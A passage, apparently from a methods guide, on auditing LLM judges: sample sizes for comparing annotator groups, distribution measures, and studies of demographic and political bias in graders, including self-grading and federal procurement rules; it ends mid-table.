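6. For each group, compute how often its members flag, their agreement with the scorer, kappa, the share of their flags that the scorer misses, the false positive rate and the noise ceiling.

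The number of labels depends on the smallest gap worth finding. Suppose the scorer agrees with one group 80% of the time and with another 75%. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of announcing a gap that does not exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. Those two standards produce the 7.85 in this formula for the number of independent judgments needed from each group:

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{(0.80 - 0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}100$$

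Detecting a ten-point gap in agreement (80% and 70%) takes about 290 judgments per group, but detecting a two-point gap (80% and 78%) takes about 6,500. Miss rates are harder to estimate than agreement because only the responses a group flags count towards them. If a group flags 20% of responses, 1,100 judgments contain about 220 flags.

Omar and colleagues often found that about 100 texts were enough to test whether a judge does about as well as one more rater. But a sample of that size would not reliably reveal a five-point gap between two groups.

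The word "independent" matters here. A strict rater is strict on every response, so 50 labels from one person carry less information about a group than one label each from 50 people. Suppose 5% of the variation in whether raters match the scorer comes from lasting differences between raters. Then

$$\text{independent judgments} = \frac{\text{all judgments}}{1 + 0.05 \times (\text{labels per rater} - 1)}$$

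If 100 members of a group label 25 responses each, their 2,500 judgments provide about as much information about the group as 1,140 independent ones. If ten members label 250 each, their 2,500 judgments provide only as much as about 190 independent ones, so the study would mostly describe those ten people rather than the group.

Responses repeat too, since several raters label each one. A bootstrap accounts for both kinds of repetition. It draws raters at random from each group, allowing repeats, draws responses the same way, and recomputes the gap between the groups. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a range for the true gap. If the range runs from −2 to 9 points, the study doesn't show which group the scorer matches better.

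Testing many groups creates false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, this raises the number of judgments needed per group from 1,100 to about 1,850. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore name two or three main comparisons in advance and treat any others as leads for a later study.

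Some groups will be too small to test. The auditor should list them as untested instead of merging them into a larger category, where a difference could be hidden.

### Comparing ratings on a scale

Many scorers use scales, such as the one from "only pro" to "only con", and a group's average rating can hide how its members differ. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that swears about male politicians telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness from 1 to 5. The men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5 (0.375 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1), but the men's ratings were all near the middle, while the women's ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive".

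Earth mover's distance measures this difference as the smallest average distance that one group's ratings must move to match the other's. Turning the men's ratings into the women's means moving both 2s down to 1, leaving one 3 where it is, and moving the other 3 up to 5. That takes 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4 steps for four people, so the distance is 4 / 4 = 1.

The general formula gets the same answer from running totals. Here p and q are the two groups' shares at each point of the scale, and K is the number of points:

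$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j \right|$$

| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The differences add up to a distance of 1. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, when everyone in one group answers 1 and everyone in the other answers 5. Occhipinti and colleagues divide the distance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score, which is 0.75 here. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical. Eight people are far too few to establish that men and women in general see the comment differently, but the example shows why an auditor should compare distributions as well as averages.

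### Which groups LLM judges match

Occhipinti and colleagues applied this score to 23 language models with downloadable weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions and are the kind developers normally use as judges. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails, each on a five-point scale. The 43,402 human ratings, from 971 annotators, came from the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled for their 2025 study. For each text, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers and compared that spread with each group's ratings.

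With no demographic information in the prompt, every instruction-tuned model gave answers closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black annotators across the three tasks combined. The average gap in similarity was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the answers by one step on the scale. Similarity to men and to women was almost the same. Most of the instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest annotators.

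Part of the racial gap arises because many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator but several White annotators, and a model's score is less likely to match a single rating than to fall within the range of several. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text, the gap shrank but stayed in the same direction in all twelve models. They therefore interpret the order of the groups but not the size of the gaps.

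Over the three tasks together, all 23 models were also closest to college-educated annotators, but for the twelve instruction-tuned models this depended on the task. All twelve were closest to college-educated annotators on politeness, but nine were closest to those with a high-school education or less on offensiveness. Offensiveness is probably the most similar of the three tasks to value and safety scoring, so an auditor should not assume that a judge used for such scoring leans towards college-educated people. Models were also closer to White than to Black annotators by a smaller margin on offensiveness, at 0.023, and this gap appeared in nine models.

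Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts for each. They estimated how an annotator's gender, race and education affected the chance that a model would give the same label.

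The models did not consistently agree more with any one group. They agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White annotators on the only one of the two toxicity datasets that recorded race. The paper expresses each group effect as a probability, where 0.50 means no lean, and all of them fell between 0.46 and 0.55. The amount of disagreement among annotators about a text predicted whether a model would match any one of them far better than group membership did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when language models label data.

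The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both took their offensiveness and politeness data from POPQUORN, and both found that the models' ratings on it were closer to those of White annotators. The exception in the study by Brown and colleagues comes from a toxicity dataset that the other study did not use. Its annotators were volunteers, and most were not White. All three models leaned the same way within each dataset, so the researchers suspected that the cause was the annotator pools or the tasks, not the models.

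They also sorted everyone into two categories per characteristic, such as White and non-White. This can make real differences cancel out. In the politeness data, Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black annotators rated emails 0.028 above the overall average (on a scale from 0 to 1) and Asian annotators 0.027 below it. A combined non-White category would be close to the average, so almost no difference would show.

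The two papers also use different measures. Brown and colleagues counted only exact matches, so when an annotator answers 1, a model that answers 2 is scored as just as wrong as one that answers 5. Earth mover's distance gives credit for near misses and can detect a small shift in the whole distribution. The papers also differ in what they look for. One looks for an order of groups that recurs across models, and the other looks for an effect large enough to worry a researcher. A small lean shared by nearly every judge would be consistent with both results.

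A small lean in the judge's labels will rarely change a broad average. But if developers train a classifier on those labels, the classifier may turn a slight tendency into a firm rule, as with the pools of older and younger annotators.

DICES is too small to settle whether GPT-4's safety labels lean toward particular groups. A 2024 study by Movva and colleagues compared those labels with the DICES raters by gender and race, and it is sometimes cited as evidence that there is no lean. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) lists the study's result as "no clear demographic alignment". But the 104 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues kept for the 350 conversations fall into five racial or ethnic groups, averaging about 21 people each. If people in the same group typically differ by 12 points in how often they match GPT-4, two groups would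 have to differ by about 10 points for a study of this size to detect the difference reliably, and it could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

Recruiting more people from a group makes the estimate of a scorer's agreement with that group more precise, but it doesn't increase the agreement. Lai and colleagues compared four small language models with the annotators of D3CODE, the dataset from 21 countries. The largest of the ten groups they compared was men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, with 169 people. When the researchers based each model's profile on its behaviour on three other datasets, this group was consistently the least similar to the models. About 22% of its members were among the quarter of annotators most like the model, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The ranking is tentative, because the order of the groups changed from model to model when the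 profiles were based on D3CODE itself.

### Prompting a judge to answer as a group

If a judge matches one group poorly, a developer may try telling it to answer as a member of that group. Hu and Collier found that such prompts helped modestly at best. Occhipinti and colleagues added a line to the prompt assigning the judge one or two characteristics, such as a race and an age band, to test whether this moved it towards the named group.

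For the eleven base models, the added line improved the match with every group on average. For the twelve instruction-tuned models, the overall effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The match improved for White annotators, men and people with a college degree, and worsened for women and for Asian and Black annotators. In offensiveness ratings, telling a judge that it was Black lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074. Telling it that it was a Black woman lowered its similarity to Black women by 0.087, the largest effect in the study. Larger models did no better. A second prompt format, in which the model stated the identity itself as if in an interview, produced worse results.

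Telling the judges to answer as a member of a group raised their ratings too much. On the five-point offensiveness scale, Black annotators rated comments about 0.2 points higher than the average annotator, but telling the judges to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by about 0.3. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but telling the judges to answer as a woman raised their ratings by about 0.16. The models apparently reproduced an expectation that these groups take offence easily.

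The same upward push brought the judges' politeness ratings closer to the human average, because they had started out too low (0.38 against 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1). But only five of the eleven profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from that average. A rise in a group's similarity score therefore does not alone show that a prompt captures the group's view.

An auditor can separate the two effects with the labels from the subgroup study. The auditor subtracts the judge's average rating without the profile from its average with the profile, then compares the difference with how far the group's average is from the overall average. If the group rates 0.2 points above average and the profile adds 0.2, the prompt may be working. If every profile adds about the same amount, the prompt only makes the judge harsher or milder, which the developer could do more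 openly by changing the cut-off.

These results come from English texts and models of at most 70 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved labelling values or stances. A newer judge might do better, but the developer would need labels from real members of the group to find out, and would then have less reason to simulate the group.

### What routine validation leaves out

Published checks of LLM judges usually include too few people to measure agreement group by group. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether chatbots flatter users, encourage dependence on themselves or behave in other socially harmful ways, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Six annotators checked the judge on 90 responses, working in three pairs that labelled 30 each. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa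 0.76).

This check is better than many because it includes a noise ceiling. But agreement with the judge ranged from 76.7% to 93.3% across the six annotators, and the study's data cannot explain the difference. The lower figure is based on 30 responses, so it is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction. If the gap is real, it could reflect carelessness, a personal habit or a view that millions of people share. The paper doesn't report the annotators' ages, beliefs or other characteristics.

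A second check, with 20 responses for each of nine kinds of behaviour, found a weakness that was not visible in the pooled figure. On flattery, the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%. The three judges agreed fairly well with one another on a much larger set of responses, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.82, so they seem to share an interpretation of flattery that differs from the annotators'. An auditor who validated one judge against another would have missed this, and could also miss cases where all the judges differ from a particular group of people.

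*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gives language models pairs of equally qualified candidates who differ in characteristics such as race and gender, and asks either who is likely to succeed or who should succeed. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges whether the answer favours the privileged candidate, the marginalised one or neither. Only one person, an author of the paper, checked these judgements. The author labelled 720 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with 98.8% of them (kappa 0.978).

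The sample is large enough to estimate agreement to within about one point, but only one person annotated it, so it can't be used to calculate a noise ceiling or compare groups. The paper acknowledges that the annotator knew the study's hypotheses, and it adds a check by a second model, GPT-5.6-sol, which matched the judge 99.2% of the time. Such a narrow check is less of a problem here than it would be on other tasks, because readers can usually see which candidate an answer favours. Seven of the nine disagreements were about whether an answer favoured anyone at all. If groups of readers differ on this task, it is probably over these borderline answers, but a single annotator can't show whether they do.

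Adding annotators doesn't help if the researchers then merge their labels. For *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text, 35 annotators labelled 20 samples each, and the paper compares GPT-4o with their majority vote. Those 700 labels would have been enough for a crude subgroup check. With two groups of equal size, and the same allowance for repeated raters as before, the check could reliably detect a gap in agreement of about 13 points. The researchers would only have needed to ask each annotator a few questions about themselves and keep a file of the unmerged labels.

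## Testing the graders of political slant

Companies that call a chatbot politically neutral often base this claim on an LLM judge's scores, but the people who have to accept those scores disagree about politics.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic published their evaluations a month apart in late 2025. They define bias differently, so their scores are not comparable.

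| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, with five questions on each of 100 topics, from charged liberal to charged conservative | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each making a request from two opposing sides |
| What the grader compares | One answer with a written standard | The two answers in a pair with each other |
| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the chatbot's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusal | Unequal depth, engagement or evidence (with separate scores for opposing views and refusals) |
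| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Check on the grader | Reference answers that illustrate the company's standard | Regrading by Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |

OpenAI scores bias from 0 to 1. The worst scores for its older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers did not score zero, so a score of 0.1 is closer to the company's ideal than its distance from zero suggests. OpenAI's post does not report how often the grader agrees with human raters.

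Anthropic reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 and Gemini did not, so some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may come from that difference.

Both evaluations score replies to single prompts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested newer models in 7,500 longer conversations, most of which began with a scripted user revealing a political view. On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in 5% or less of its answers to anyone else. An evaluation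 that sends one prompt at a time could miss both patterns, even if its grader made no errors.

### Why agreement between graders is weak evidence

Anthropic had other models regrade some of the pairs. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the results did not depend strongly on the choice of grader.

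The 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs pass: the six chatbots' scores average about 90%. At that rate, as in the earlier example of 100 responses, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so 92% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.56. The human figure of 85% may have come from a set with a different mix of even-handed and slanted pairs. If half of those pairs were even-handed, the kappa would be 0.70, higher than the models'.

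GPT-5 and Claude may also make the same mistakes, since they used the same rubric and were probably trained on much of the same text. The people may have agreed less because their politics differed, and a test of slant should record that kind of disagreement.

The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic examined these cases by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, or in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude graded such pairs as failures. The graders were applying different standards of equal treatment, and an agreement rate cannot show which standard is right. Part of the gap may also exist because Anthropic could not match the two graders' cut-offs exactly.

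Anthropic also reports a correlation of 0.86 between the even-handedness scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the chatbots. Because there were only six chatbots and one scored far below the rest, the correlation is weak evidence that the two graders would rank the other five in the same order.

### Control texts

An auditor can test a grader more directly with texts whose slant is already known. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) gave three such texts to three judges (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the judges' average scores were +50.1 for a clearly left-leaning text, −62.3 for a clearly right-leaning text and +15.5 for a balanced text.

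The judges put the texts in the correct order but scored the balanced one well to the left of zero. Their scores for that text had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so judges can agree closely on a score that is off-centre.

The offset affects how to interpret the benchmark's results. Seven of the eight chatbots tested averaged between +25 and +39, and Grok averaged −8. Measured from the balanced text's score instead of from zero, the seven lean left by 9 to 23 points and Grok leans right by 23. If Grok had no lean and zero were the neutral score, its average would fall at least 8 points from zero by chance about 27% of the time. If the balanced text's score were neutral and known exactly, Grok's average would fall at least 23 points from it by chance less than 1% of the time.

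The scoring formula may be at fault rather than the judges. The judges rate five traits that count as liberal and five that count as conservative, and one of the ten is nuanced pragmatism. A balanced text is nuanced almost by definition, so it earns points for whichever side that trait counts toward. The text may also have leaned slightly left, and one example is not enough to tell.

The right-leaning text scored 78 points from the balanced one, while the left-leaning text scored only 35 points from it. Either the judges react more strongly to conservative content or the right-leaning text was more extreme. To find out which, an auditor needs mirrored texts:

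1. Choose at least ten issues. For each, write a left-leaning and a right-leaning text of the same length, structure and force, and a balanced text that gives both sides equal space.
2. Ask people from both sides, without telling them the intended labels, to rate how far each text leans. Rewrite any text that the two groups place very differently from its intended position.
3. Run the grader and compare the left and right distances from the balanced text, issue by issue.

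If the right-leaning texts are consistently further from the balanced ones than the left-leaning texts are, the grader will exaggerate conservative slant relative to liberal slant.

### Hiding names

A grader may react to who appears in a text instead of what the text argues. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which this could easily happen. It asked seven language models to analyse made-up violations of international law by one country against another, then swapped the two countries and asked again. The facts stayed the same, so an even-handed model should have given equivalent answers.

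Claude Opus 4.5 compared each pair of answers for differences in framing, severity, argument, legal standards and responsibility. It scored each of these five differences from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 15. The main country pairs were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. As controls, the researchers used fictional countries and pairs such as France and Germany. All seven models treated the main pairs less evenly than the controls, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

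The judge could have created this gap by scoring the same criticism as harsher when it concerned one country. To test this, the researchers hid the country names in a subset of the prompts and answers and had Claude and a second judge, GLM-4.7, score them again. The scores changed only slightly, so the names probably did not cause the gap. The judge also scored every pair twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order, because LLM judges can be sensitive to answer order.

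Abboud and colleagues also reworded the opening sentence of a prompt but kept the countries in place, to measure how much two answers differ when nothing important has changed. The answers still differed, and swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that difference. Without this comparison, an auditor might mistake a model's ordinary inconsistency for bias.

Two annotators checked 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores, and they agreed reasonably well with the main judge. But the study covers 32 country pairs, so the annotators saw fewer than two examples per country pair on average, which is too few to show whether the judge is accurate about any particular conflict.

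Masking is less effective for domestic politics. An auditor can delete "Democrat", "Republican" and every politician's name from an answer about gun control, but the arguments will still reveal which side it takes. Swapping the party labels is more useful here. If a grader rates the same promise to repair bridges as neutral from one party and partisan from the other, its rating depends on the party.

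### Swapping the judge

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians. Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote all of Grokipedia. Four judges (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

The judges differed widely in how often they found bias. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, and Claude only 25%. Across all four judges, 39% of the ratings for Grokipedia and 29.7% of those for Wikipedia were "biased", but Claude gave more than half of the "biased" ratings. With a different panel, both percentages could be much lower.

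The comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable, because all four judges rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. The prompt's definition of neutrality was modelled on Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same and 94% kept their direction. But language models are commonly pretrained on Wikipedia, so all four judges may favour its style, and swapping one judge for another would not reveal this.

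Timoneda's audit shows why an auditor should also compare judges topic by topic. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer, and their stance scores correlated at 0.92 overall. The correlation was also 0.92 on abortion, but only 0.40 on gun control. The judges agreed 96% of the time on whether a gun-control answer took a position, refused or stated a view as plain fact, but they often disagreed about what the position was. On 22% of the gun-control answers that both scored, their scores differed by at least three points on the 0-to-10 scale.

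One of the study's findings depends on this choice of judge. With the two judges' scores combined, Grok's answers on gun control followed the view the user had expressed on abortion. With Claude's scores alone, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The other main results held under either judge, so the overall correlation was a fair guide to most of the study but not to this finding.

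Disagreement between judges can also reveal a badly written rubric. In a small pilot, Timoneda told the judges to count pushing back on a user as a lean away from the user's side, although the scale measured positions on abortion itself. In one conversation, the user called for a total ban without exceptions, and the chatbot argued for some exceptions. One judge gave the reply a 6 because it opposed the user, while the other gave it a 3 because it still supported a strict ban. The correlation between the judges' scores was −0.17, and it rose to 0.73 on a sample of 30 replies after Timoneda rewrote the rule.

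Judges may agree on a chatbot's political stance but disagree on how much it shifts when a user reveals an identity and an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used three judges to measure these shifts in 13 models. The correlations between pairs of judges were at least 0.91 for the models' starting positions, but only 0.38 to 0.76 for the shifts. A shift is calculated by subtracting one score from another, which removes the large differences that every judge detects, so each judge's own errors make up more of what remains.

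Fu and colleagues assume that a judge's bias stays about the same before and after the user speaks, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. This assumption would fail if a judge exaggerated conservative slant more than liberal slant, and the lopsided control scores in PoliticsBench suggest that some judges may do so. An auditor can check the assumption by having the judge score mirrored control texts in both conditions.

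Faulty prompts can also mislead every judge in the same way. Chalkidis (2026) found in *Templated or fully synthetic* that a model's apparent stances depend on how researchers build the test prompts. Fixed templates with an inserted topic exaggerated the model's lean in the direction of the inserted text, most visibly when the user was supposed to be neutral. Swapping judges tests only the scoring, so the auditor should vary the prompts separately.

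### Asking readers

Graders can agree with each other and still give scores that ordinary readers would reject. Timoneda scored 700 answers about abortion by hand and compared the two judges' scores with these. The judges gave stance scores to only 145 of the answers, and 78% of their scores were within one point of Timoneda's. They left out the other 555 because they labelled them refusals or disagreed about the label. Timoneda had placed 208 of those at 6 or 7, slightly towards legal abortion, so treating hedged answers as refusals can hide a mild lean. The chatbot never argued for restricting abortion, so the check could not reveal errors on conservative answers.

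Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected judgments from the public instead. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers side by side and judged their partisan slant. They made 180,126 evaluations, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views.

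Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but that Republicans perceived a stronger slant. A grader that closely matches Democrats' ratings may therefore understate the slant that Republicans perceive. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, which were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

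Perceived slant has its own weakness as a measure, because people can see a true statement as partisan. Hall acknowledges in Harrison's article that an answer readers find neutral may be factually wrong, and that facts or principles may sometimes have to outweigh perceptions. Hall also said in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need new human ratings to demonstrate that.

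In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether people on both sides of an issue approve of an answer. They showed 7,434 Americans answers about 20 issues that are mainly about values, such as abortion and gun control. Participants gave their own position on each issue and rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

For each answer, let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval from the two sides, from 0 to 1. The researchers first discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without losing approval from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, 𝒫. The most neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

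$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The study applies this rule to each issue separately, but the averages over all 20 issues show how it works.

| Type of answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, told to give one paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
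| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answers had the same small gap as GPT's balanced ones, but both sides liked them less, so they were not on the frontier. The balanced answers were the most neutral type on 60% of the issues. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were all more popular with liberals on average.

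Grouping people by their position on each issue, instead of by party, also avoids placing every issue on a single left-right scale. In this study, people's opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little connection to whether they were generally liberal or conservative.

Approval is also an imperfect measure of fairness. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to an answer for including the other side. A grader could correctly score an answer as giving both sides equal space and still fail to predict that one side dislikes it.

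### What counts as a grader's error

A grader's "error" means something different under each definition of neutrality.

| Neutral means | The grader is wrong when | Labels needed to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets a written standard of objectivity (OpenAI) | Its score departs from a careful reading of the standard | Labels from people trained on the standard |
| Opposing requests get equal treatment (Anthropic) | It passes an unequal pair or fails an equal one | Blind labels for whole pairs |
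| Readers perceive no partisan slant (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall) | It reports a slant that readers do not perceive, or misses one that they do | Ratings from voters of each party |
| Both sides approve as much as possible, and about equally (Stray and colleagues) | It misjudges how much either side approves | Approval ratings from each side of the issue |

Whether a grader is right to label a refusal "neutral" can depend on the definition of neutrality. If a chatbot refuses to discuss whether the country should lower its cap on migration, OpenAI's grader should count the refusal as bias unless there is a valid reason for it. If the chatbot also refuses the opposite request, Anthropic's grader may rate the two responses as equal, though it scores refusals separately. Readers may see no slant in a refusal, but Stray and colleagues note that an answer without slant can still get little approval.

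Results for Grok show how much the definition can matter. Readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall rated xAI's models as having the second-strongest left-leaning slant, while Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness with Anthropic's grader. In PoliticsBench, Grok was the only chatbot with an average score to the right of zero. These studies did not all test the same version of Grok, and its politics can change between versions, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. But a claim about whether Grok is neutral means little without the version tested and the definition used.

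Stray and colleagues criticise the developers for not rigorously defining "balance", "bias" and "neutral", omitting human evaluations and hiding details of their methods. The complaint about human evaluations is largely fair, since OpenAI reports no human agreement figure and Anthropic reports only one, for agreement between people. The complaint about hidden methods is too broad, because Anthropic published its test prompts and its grader's instructions. An outsider can therefore collect human labels for the same pairs and calculate the grader's error rates.

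### When a company's model grades its own answers

In both evaluations, the company used its own model to grade its own chatbots. The grader and the chatbot may have learned the same idea of a good political answer. A Claude grader, for example, may reward the habits that Claude's character training produced. Hiding the chatbot's name would not solve this problem, because the grader could reward those habits even if the name "Claude" had no effect on its scores.

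Anthropic replies that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 produced broadly similar results as graders, but acknowledges that other graders might give different scores. Anthropic also trained Claude Opus 4.1, so that model is not an independent check. GPT-5's regrading is better evidence, though it covered a subsample of only 250 prompts. As a grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. This is evidence against strong favouritism, but the grader could still have added a few points to Claude's scores.

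In its post, OpenAI says it refined the grader's instructions over several rounds and checked its accuracy against the reference answers, but it does not address the objection directly. The post compares only OpenAI's own models, so a grader that underrated bias by the same amount in all of them would not distort the ranking. But GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers alongside those of older models. If it gives better scores to answers in its own style, that could account for part of the 30% improvement.

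The encyclopedia audit provides a small independent test. Grok rated Grokipedia, which it wrote, as less neutral than Wikipedia. But the gap between the two in average size of bias was smaller with Grok than with any other judge, at 0.04 points compared with 0.24 for Claude. A judge that rarely finds bias will tend to show a small gap, but DeepSeek found bias least often and still showed a larger gap than Grok. This is consistent with Grok being mildly lenient toward Grokipedia, although one pair of encyclopedias is not enough to establish it.

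To test whether graders are lenient toward their own company's chatbot, an auditor can have two companies' models grade the same answers from both companies' chatbots. Suppose company A's grader gives chatbot A 94% and chatbot B 89%, while company B's grader gives them 91% and 92%. Chatbot A leads by 5 points under its own company's grader and trails by 1 point under the other, so the choice of grader moves the comparison by 6 points. This does not show which grader is wrong. To find out, the auditor should collect blind labels from people on both sides of each issue for the pairs on which the graders disagree.

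### Federal purchasing rules

US federal agencies now have to consider political neutrality when they buy language models. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put accuracy and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

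In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, telling agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, according to ExecutiveGov. A May 2026 letter from the Department of Energy explains that agencies must include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models and enforce them through contracts.

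AI vendors seeking government contracts must also measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), a law firm summary, lists model, system or data cards, with the model's benchmark scores, among the documents vendors must provide.

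None of these requirements checks the grader that produced a score. The two principles themselves don't specify a test, a grader or an acceptable error rate. Hall likewise wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's effort did not yet offer guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. A vendor could therefore honestly submit an excellent score from a slanted grader.

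A benchmark score also cannot establish whether a developer intentionally built in partisan judgments. A chatbot may lean to one side unintentionally because of its training data, and a developer who planned a slant could still do well on a benchmark that does not detect it. The score is better evidence about whether the chatbot is a neutral tool, if the agency knows which definition of neutrality the benchmark uses.

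An agency that wants the grader validated could use its solicitation to require the grader's results on mirrored control texts, scores from a second grader built by another company, and a measure of how closely the grader agrees with voters of each party, all broken down by topic. The vendor should also submit the individual answers and grades so that the agency's own annotators can relabel a random sample.

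## Working out how far classifier errors move an evaluation result

An auditor who has human labels for a sample of answers can calculate how far a scorer's errors have moved a published rate. Sometimes the errors are large enough to reverse a ranking.

### How the better model can look worse

As in the earlier example of chatbots A and B, the measured rate combines the one-sided answers that the scorer catches with the acceptable ones that it misreads:

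$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

The true rate here is the share of answers that human annotators would flag if they labelled all of them.

Suppose 14% of model X's answers and 10% of model Y's are one-sided. A classifier catches 80% of the one-sided answers from either model. It wrongly flags 4% of X's acceptable answers but 12% of Y's, because Y writes in a style that the classifier misreads. For every 1,000 answers from each model, the counts are:

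| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 140 | 100 |
| One-sided answers flagged | 112 | 80 |
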